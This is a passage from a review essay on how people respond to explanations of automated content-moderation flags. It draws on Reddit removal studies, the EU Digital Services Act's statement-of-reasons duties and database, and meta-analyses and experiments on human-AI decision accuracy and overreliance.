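Flag reviewers could use disagreement in the same way. A high toxicity score on a comment the community welcomed might be a reason to look for reclaimed slang or an inside joke, though a hostile community may also welcome abuse. Lambert and colleagues studied how moderators used the predictions but didn't measure whether the tool made their decisions more accurate.

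### How people feel about losing a post

Reddit is the main source of evidence about people whose posts were removed. Volunteers run its communities, called subreddits, and often use bots. Some moderators explain removals in a public comment or a private message, while others remove posts without explanation.

*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after one of their posts was removed. About 60% disagreed that the removal was fair, and 24% agreed. In their written answers, 37% said they didn't understand why the post was removed. Nearly 42% hadn't known about the removal until the researchers contacted them.

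About 40% of the participants said they had received an explanation. Those who said so were more likely to consider the removal fair (a coefficient of 0.384, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and slightly more likely to say they would post in the community again (0.088).

Some of the difference in perceived fairness may come simply from being told about the removal. People who had noticed the removal also considered it fairer, and those who hadn't noticed it presumably reported no explanation. The analysis of explanations adjusted for age, education, gender and Reddit history, but not for whether people had noticed the removal, so it partly compares people who already knew about the removal with people who had just heard about it from a stranger.

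The content of an explanation seemed to matter too. Among people who had received one, those who had learned something new from it gave higher fairness ratings. Whether they thought a person or a bot had provided it made no significant difference. Jhaver and colleagues note that human moderators often paste in prepared text, so their explanations can look like a bot's. Half of the recipients thought a bot had written to them, and nearly a third weren't sure.

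The researchers suggest that explanations can help moderators gain users' trust, but they measured perceived fairness and willingness to return, not trust in whatever flagged the post. A user might consider a removal fair because the rule is reasonable and still think the bot is crude. People who said they had read the rules before posting were less likely to consider the removal fair, perhaps because they believed they had complied. The researchers couldn't check whether the removals were justified, so some of these people may have been right.

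### What people post afterwards

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, examined how removal explanations related to users' later activity in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. According to the abstract, explanations lowered the odds that a user's later posts would be removed, and explanations from people had no significant advantage over those from bots. Users who received explanations also posted less afterwards, as Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023) note in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*.

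A newer study by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu, which Alsup (2026) describes in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, had similar results. It covers about 10,000 users and more than 99,000 posts in 40 subreddits. Users who had a post removed later broke fewer rules and received more upvotes, and the association was stronger when they had received an explanation or guidelines.

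#### People who see someone else's explanation

Moderators often explain removals in public, so other users can read the reason too. In the bystander study, Jhaver and colleagues identified 636 removal explanations from June 2022 in two large subreddits, r/AskReddit and r/science. They defined bystanders as everyone who commented in those discussions except the people whose posts were removed. They compared nearly 10,000 bystanders with users who had not commented in such a discussion, matching the two groups on past activity, past removals, vocabulary and other factors.

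Over the next six months, bystanders posted more than the comparison group, and a larger share of their posts were comments. The rate at which moderators removed their posts did not change. Shan and Qiu, by contrast, found that users seemed to learn from other people's removals.

The increase in posting may have more to do with how users were selected than with explanations. Bystanders had to have commented in June 2022, while users in the comparison group only had to have posted at some time in the previous six months and might have left Reddit by June. People known to be active in June would probably post more in July whatever they had read. Matching on earlier activity reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Some bystanders may also never have seen the explanation, since they could have commented before the moderator posted it and not come back.

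#### Bots, teams and named moderators

In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) analysed 11.8 million moderation messages sent to 9.3 million Reddit users from 2021 to 2025. They compared messages from bots, from shared accounts used by moderation teams, and from moderators' personal accounts. For each user, they estimated the probability of a sharp fall in posting and of an unusually high rate of further moderation. They defined compliance as the absence of both.

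Compliance was highest after messages from bots, averaging 0.078 more on a scale from 0 to 1 than after messages from team accounts and 0.045 more than after messages from personal accounts. Withdrawal was highest after messages from team accounts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a message from a bot feels impersonal and rule-bound, while a message from a faceless team makes an appeal seem pointless.

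The bots also had easier cases. About 55% of their messages concerned account problems, such as an account that was too new, compared with 15% of the messages from personal accounts. Those removals don't depend on what the post says, and a new account will eventually be old enough even if its owner learns nothing. Bots did better within every category of violation, so the mix of categories can't fully explain their advantage, but moderators may still leave the simple cases in each category to the bots.

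Longer messages were associated with more repeat violations, especially after harmful or illegal posts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a long justification provokes resistance, but moderators may also write their longest messages to their most persistent rule-breakers. The researchers say that their data can't establish causes. Because every user in the data had received a message, the study also can't show whether an explanation is better than no message.

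#### Why fewer removals may not mean better flags

None of these studies can isolate trust in a classifier. An explanation on Reddit also tells users that their post was removed, and it usually comes from a community whose moderators put in more effort in other ways. Many bots apply fixed rules rather than a trained classifier. The logs don't measure trust, and even if users had been asked about it, they often couldn't have told what had flagged their post.

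Using later removals to measure success also ignores whether the first removal was right. Suppose a bot removes a post for containing a slur that the author was reclaiming, and explains that the community bans the word. If the author never uses it again, the logs record one fewer violation and the explanation appears to have worked, even though a false positive has suppressed acceptable speech. An author who learns to disguise real abuse from the filter would also appear to have improved. Researchers would have to judge the content of the posts to tell these outcomes apart.

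#### A live trial

*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) reports a live experiment on Reddit in which researchers decided which users saw guidance while writing a post. Reddit's AutoModerator bot removed 34.9% fewer posts by users with the guidance, and other users reported those users' posts 9.4% less often. Removals by human moderators did not change significantly overall, but among users who submitted a post, those with the guidance had 17.7% more posts removed by moderators. Perhaps some posts that the bot would otherwise have removed reached human moderators instead.

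The trial measured removals and reports. Neither it nor the Reddit studies of logs and moderators measured trust in a classifier or counted how many wrong flags people caught in a live system. Calabrese and colleagues measured how well professionals detected wrong flags, but they used research posts with simulated errors. A platform could measure this detection in live use by showing tags to a random half of its moderators and having a second team judge a sample of the same posts without seeing the tags or the moderators' decisions.

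### What EU law requires platforms to tell authors

In the European Union, an explanation to the author is a legal duty. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires hosting services to give a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when they restrict content that they consider illegal or contrary to their terms. The duty covers demotion, loss of payments and account suspension as well as removal. It doesn't apply to deceptive bulk advertising, or where the service has no contact details for the user. The statement must include:

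- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long
- the facts behind the decision, including, where relevant, whether it followed a report
- where applicable, how the service used automation in making the decision, and whether automation found the content
- the law or contract term at issue, and why the content falls under it
- how the user can challenge the decision.

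Article 17 requires a platform to disclose that a classifier was involved, but not the classifier's score, the words that influenced it or how the classifier works. The platform has to justify its decision under the rule it applied. Its statement could give a correct justification even if the classifier flagged the post for an irrelevant reason, and the user couldn't tell this from the statement. The statement does have to be specific enough for the user to use the available remedies effectively.

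Under Article 15, services must publish a separate report, at least once a year, with indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. A user who learns from a statement that software made the decision would have to look up that report to find out how often such decisions are wrong, and would get only a general figure.

Platforms must also give users at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, which can't be made by automation alone. Small companies are generally exempt from the complaints rules but still have to give reasons. The yearly reports must include the number of decisions reversed after complaints. This number is one of the few public signs of wrong flags, though Agarwal and colleagues point out that it is only a minimum count.

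### What the filed statements contain

Online platforms must also submit their decisions and statements of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission, as *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains. By 16 November 2026, the database listed more than 4.7 billion statements, according to *Record Sufficiency* (2026). It leaves out the moderated content for privacy reasons, so researchers can check only how informative the stated reason is, not whether the decision was right.

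*Record Sufficiency* examines 25 statements about moderation decisions, one from each of 25 platforms, including Reddit, Pinterest and Airbnb. A language model graded each statement against ten questions, and the paper's author checked the grades. Every statement made clear which platform had decided, whether the decision was automated and what restriction followed. But in 18 of the 25, no free-text field explained why the item broke the rule. Most of those 18 repeated the rule or its category, described the review process or named no rule at all.

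The other seven include very short reasons, such as a photograph rejected for a "Photo Quality Issue". Under a stricter reading, only one of the 25 statements gave a full reason. It named two permissions that a browser extension had requested but didn't use. The developer can check the claim and either remove the permissions or show where the extension uses them.

Some statements contained only enough text to complete the form. One had "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts of the case, and another listed five possible reasons. An automatic check for blank fields would have accepted both.

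A sample of 25 statements is too small to support an estimate for billions, and 23 of them came from a single day. The public entry may also contain less information than the message the user receives. For example, none of the 25 entries included a way to appeal, but the database has no field for that information, which the law requires in the message to the user.

#### Broad categories

The form encourages vague answers. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, cite an estimate that over 99.8% of statements rely on the platform's own terms rather than on a law. The platform must choose one of 17 categories for each statement. One is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", and its subcategories include nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories. Since any breach of the platform's rules is also a breach of its terms,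 a platform can nearly always choose this category truthfully.

Ranucci and colleagues also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, match the policies of 31 large services to the categories. Of its 6,225 assignments, 21.4% were to that broad category. This is weaker evidence than the overlap in the form, because in a sample checked by one person, only about 30% of the model's assignments matched that person's. It also concerns the platforms' written rules, not their decisions. The researchers recommend different forms for different kinds of service, with more compulsory fields. More fields would help only if platforms filled them in properly, and the word "VIDE" suggests that some wouldn't.

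#### Who or what made the decision

Even the disclosure of automation can be unreliable. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) summarises research showing that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but no fully automated decisions in the database. The companies may have used different definitions in the two places, but a reader of the database would still have concluded that a person took part in every decision.

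People can't adjust their trust in a classifier if they don't know that it made the decision. If users wrongly think a person judged their posts, a survey would measure their trust in human moderators instead of the classifier.

### Students accused of using AI

Article 17 covers hosting services that restrict users' content, so it doesn't apply to a university that marks down a student's essay because it was flagged as machine-written. What the student sees depends on the detector and the university's procedure. A label or number alone, which Goldbach objects to, gives the student little to respond to. The student would have more to respond to if the detector marked passages and commented on them, as TELL does.

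A student would also need to know which labels the university counts as a flag. The false positive rate depends on that choice, so the same report could be fairly strong evidence at one university and weak evidence at another.

The research on moderation is a poor guide to how teachers use a detector or how students defend themselves, because none of these studies observed either. A Snapchat moderator can check a tagged phrase against the policy, but a teacher can't tell who wrote a highlighted sentence by rereading it. Better evidence would have to come from outside the essay, such as drafts, the document's editing history or a conversation with the student about the argument. A more detailed explanation from the detector can't replace this evidence, and it may make teachers feel less need to ask for it.

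## Meta-analyses and the argument that explanations must be checkable

Few experiments have tested explanations for text flags, and most are small. A meta-analysis combines many experiments into one average, giving more weight to the more precise ones, so it can reveal an effect that no single experiment could detect. Researchers first convert the results to a common scale. One such scale is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Another is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

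The meta-analyses relevant to flagging combine studies of text, images, numbers and video. They can test general claims, such as the claim that explanations usually improve decisions, but they can't predict what a particular moderation tool will do.

### Explainability and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found a correlation of 0.196 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. This is weak on the paper's own scale (0.1 to 0.3), although Atf and Lewis call it moderate in the abstract. Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

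Results also varied across the studies, and about 78% of that variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Based on the published variance, the true correlation in a new, similar study could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.37. The tweet experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, in which explanations never raised trust, is therefore less unusual than it seems when compared with the average.

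Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires. The other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. The paper doesn't explain how these methods yielded correlations or how each study measured explainability. If participants rated trust and explainability on the same questionnaire, those who simply liked the system would have rated both highly.

None of this shows that the trust was deserved, because the correlation would be just as high if explanations had raised trust in good and bad classifiers alike. Atf and Lewis mention an experiment on COVID-19 misinformation in which explanations raised trust more for false claims than for true ones, and they see a risk of overreliance. But if the system had correctly labelled those claims false, the extra trust was justified. Atf and Lewis advise designers to make systems trustworthy, even if users don't trust them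 right away.

### Explanations and the quality of decisions

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In most of them, people chose between given options, as reviewers do. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). Explanations made no detectable difference to either comparison.

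| Pooled g (95% confidence interval) | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

The two columns mostly come from different experiments, so comparing them doesn't directly test the effect of adding an explanation. If researchers tended to provide explanations for harder tasks, the comparison could hide a benefit. It could also hide a mix of helpful and harmful explanations. Still, it shows no general benefit from explanations, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on them.

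The estimates closest to text flagging are less certain. On text tasks, people working with AI fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.17, but the interval (−0.47 to 0.13) includes zero. On tasks with two possible answers, the shortfall was 0.53. The analysis has no separate estimate for two-answer text tasks with explanations. Across all tasks, the true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the average shortfall, so a particular tool could do far better or worse than average.

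Who was better at the task alone mattered much more. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One of the pooled experiments shows this contrast between tasks with the same interface and the same AI accuracy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

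The toxicity experiment by Carton and colleagues is an exception to this pattern. The workers were far more accurate than the classifier on that sample, but its help did not improve their accuracy.

#### A newer analysis, run by AI agents

The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, have since automated the process. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses OpenAI models to search for experiments on generative AI, read them and extract the figures. By 26 October 2026, the analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison.

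This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The paper's text doesn't give the size of the difference, and it reports no similar association for gains over the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. The choice of comparison matters because people can do better than they would alone by following a more accurate AI more often, without catching more of its errors.

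Vaccaro and colleagues describe the finding as exploratory. They tested many overlapping characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains, which can be a sign that experiments with disappointing results went unpublished. The authors and a model from another company checked samples of the agents' work, but the authors consider their own checks too small to establish reliability.

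Neither analysis could have used the German experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues on reporting illegal posts, because that paper gives no accuracy figure for people without help.

### Checking an answer instead of finding it

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a reason why explanations so often fail. They argue that an explanation can make a person and an AI together more accurate than either alone only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. To be worth using, the explanation has to make verifying the answer take less effort than doing the task unaided.

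Their main example is a maze. Suppose an AI's answer is that a path to the exit exists. Without an explanation, a person must accept this on faith, ignore it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it quickly and see whether it crosses a wall. The person can then accept the answers that pass and solve only the mazes where the AI failed.

If the check never fails, the joint accuracy is

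accuracy = p + (1 − p) × h

where p is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy without help. In Fok and Weld's example, the task has 1,000 possible answers, the person is right 80% of the time and the AI only 10%. Together they reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. Even a very poor AI can help if its correct answers are easy to recognise.

The explanation doesn't have to be faithful for this to work. A path is just as easy to trace if the AI found the exit in some other way and drew the path afterwards. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, although it may matter for debugging.

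A faithful explanation can also fail to help in two ways. The AI may be wrong for a plausible reason, as when a classifier highlights a real insult in a comment that quotes the insult to condemn it. Or it may be right for a bad reason, as when it flags a genuine threat but highlights the name of a religion. A reviewer who recognizes that the second reason is bad may wrongly clear the post. Even a reviewer who avoids that mistake has to judge the post without the explanation's help, so it saves no time.

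Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five the person and AI together did better than both the person alone and the AI alone. They judged that the explanation didn't allow verification in the other 24, which include results on highlighting for toxic comments and fake reviews. In 21 of those, the person and AI together didn't outperform both. In the other three they did, but they also did when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

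The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable after the results were public. Someone who didn't know the results might have classified the explanations differently.

### What a reviewer can check

A highlighted slur is easy to find and easy to confirm. But in a short post the reviewer would have seen it anyway, and the hard question is whether the author is using it, quoting it or reclaiming it. Highlighting doesn't make that any easier to answer. It could save more work in a long document, where one clear violation may be enough to confirm a flag. Even then the check works in only one direction, since the absence of highlighting doesn't show that the rest is acceptable. (Fok and Weld note the same limit in the maze, where a faulty path doesn't prove that no path exists.)

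Explanations are better suited to implied stereotypes, which a reader may not think of alone but may recognise once someone spells them out. Fok and Weld compare this with research on groups, in which a member with the right answer can convince the others only if they know enough to recognise that it is right. Similarly, a moderator who has never heard the stereotype behind the Alabama joke can't tell a good explanation of it from a bad one.

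A cited policy clause lets the reviewer check that the clause exists and that the post meets its conditions, which is quicker than searching the whole policy. However, this check doesn't rule out a clause that fits better. Fok and Weld discuss a similar problem, in which an AI must say which of three exits has the shortest path. They predict that showing one path won't help much, but showing the shortest path to each exit will. A user choosing between legal provisions faces the same difficulty, which may be why near misses did so much harm in the German experiment and why two-sided explanations helped.

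A "machine-written" verdict is the hardest to check because the evidence that would settle it, such as the document's editing history, is not in the text.

When people can't check an AI's answer, they can still consider how often it is right. Fok and Weld argue that reliance is appropriate when the AI is expected to do better than the person, even if it turns out to be wrong in that case. The usual definition instead depends on the outcome. Fok and Weld's definition is fairer to a teacher who reasonably expected the AI to be more accurate, but a wrongly accused student is still harmed. Expected accuracy also doesn't account for the difference in harm between missing a machine-written essay and punishing an honest student.

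### Whether checking is worth the effort

People don't always check what they could. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. People weigh the effort of checking the AI or doing the task themselves against the benefit of getting it right. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile if

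q × B > c

where q is the chance that the AI is wrong, B is the benefit of correcting it, and c is the cost of checking. An explanation reduces overreliance if it lowers c enough.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI was right 80% of the time, or 75% in the study that varied the bonus. When it was wrong, the path it showed went through a wall.

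| What the researchers varied | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Highlighted path, easy maze (10 × 10 squares) | No detectable change, as predicted |
| Highlighted path, medium maze (25 × 25) | No detectable change, although they had predicted a fall |
| Highlighted path, hard maze (50 × 50) | Fell, as predicted |
| Path in words ("left, up, right") instead of highlighting | Higher than with highlighting in medium and hard mazes |
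| Colour change where the path crossed a wall | Fell to zero, but only 15 people saw this version |
| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | Fell |

In the bonus experiment, the AI had a 25% chance of being wrong, so checking could gain a participant an average of 12.5 cents per maze at the higher rate of 50 cents, compared with a quarter of a cent at the lower rate. In the remaining study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to use and on those for harder mazes.

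These studies are stronger evidence than Fok and Weld's table because the researchers directly varied the effort required. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that their prediction failed for medium mazes because those mazes may not have been hard enough. That may be true, but almost any failure could be explained this way unless researchers measure the effort beforehand. For moderation, they could start by comparing the time reviewers take to judge a post unaided with the time they take to check the explanation.

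A short post is like an easy maze because a reviewer can read it in seconds. This fits the results for Snapchat's moderators, who worked slightly faster with tagged posts but no more accurately. The account also implies that reviewers will check less as a classifier improves, because each check is less likely to find an error. The same explanation could then help reviewers in a queue where half the flags are wrong but go unread in one where 95% are right.

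### Cases that fit badly

In the biography experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who saw similar past cases did better than both unaided people and the classifier. Two other people's biographies can't verify someone's profession, but they helped partly by showing that the classifier had mislabelled similar texts. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can work by exposing a serious fault in the AI, though they expect this to be rare. The experiment better fits a looser version of their argument, in which an explanation must help people judge whether a particular answer is reliable, either by checking it or by learning where the AI tends to fail.

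Other cases contradict only an exaggerated version of the argument. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, describes an experiment in which feature-importance scores made people less likely to reject correct advice, but the person and AI together didn't outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In another, explanations improved accuracy in identifying poisonous mushrooms. Fok and Weld don't deny that explanations can raise accuracy. Their claim is about the person and AI together outperforming each alone, so a gain over people alone isn't a counterexample.

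The cost-benefit account is harder to reconcile with results on written explanations about hateful tweets. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, long step-by-step arguments for the wrong label swayed readers less than short ones. The account predicts more overreliance on explanations that take more effort to check, as happened with the written directions in the maze, so the longer arguments should have swayed readers more if they were harder to check. Length may therefore be a poor measure of that difficulty.

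People may not check an explanation even when checking is easy. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely examining their accuracy or logic. In the cost-benefit account, these people have decided that checking isn't worth the effort. But they may also not suspect that anything is wrong, in which case making the check easier would do little.

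### Explanations that cite evidence

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a trivia tournament, a task in which people can often recognise a right answer. In the tournament, 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the game, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer.

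The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen agent's answers were right 59.4% of the time. The players' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% they would have achieved by always picking the better of their two agents' answers. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question increased switches from a wrong answer to a right one by 12%.

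Fok and Weld would predict this, because a player who can't think of the answer can still check a suggested one against the clue. In one round, one agent agreed with the players' answer and reported 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players switched to the second agent's answer, which was correct, because its explanation cited the question.

But the researchers didn't vary the explanations. Agents that cited clues may also have been better at the game or had easier questions, and Gor and colleagues say their results can't establish a cause. Players who revised an answer also rarely cited an explanation as the reason (4.4% of cases), compared with agreement between the agents (54.8%) or their own knowledge (35.0%).

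Players also responded to the appearance of evidence. The presence of quotation marks alone predicted with 70% accuracy which explanations they would choose, but it wasn't among the best predictors of whether the agent was right. The best predictor of that was a language model's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question. A moderation model that always quoted the post could become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. A quotation from a post also may not settle the main dispute, which is about what the author meant, whereas a trivia clue can confirm an answer.

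### Telling people about a model's limits

A developer can tell users in advance where the system fails instead of explaining each answer. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this on 418 people in the UK who weren't medical experts. Each rated an AI's predictions for 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that had influenced the prediction. Some participants had learned beforehand that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction. Other groups saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, or no examples.

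The warning had no reliable effect on answers to a general trust questionnaire, but it did change people's ratings of individual predictions compared with the group that saw no examples. How closely trust matched the AI's performance differed significantly between these groups in only three of six analyses. Trust also didn't become better matched to performance over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never saw the correct diagnoses.

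Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introductions they had read beforehand. The cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well trust matched performance, and the introductions for about 3%. But much of that gap may come from the measure, because each set of cases had its own accuracy, so the standard for judging people's trust varied with the cases. In the unadjusted trust ratings, the cases accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the introductions for 5.4%.

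The experiment measured people's ratings, not whether they followed or overruled the AI. An older experiment, described in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), suggests that disclosing limits can even increase reliance. Participants used a simulated aid for spotting soldiers, and some read why it made mistakes, for instance that a tree's shading can look like a person. People relied on the aid more when they had a reason for its errors.

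People who saw the skin-lesion warning couldn't tell which predictions were fragile, because they couldn't rotate the image and try again. A warning may be more useful if it describes cases people can recognise. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it fails there. A moderator who knows that a classifier often misreads reclaimed slurs could slow down for those posts and trust the classifier more on others.
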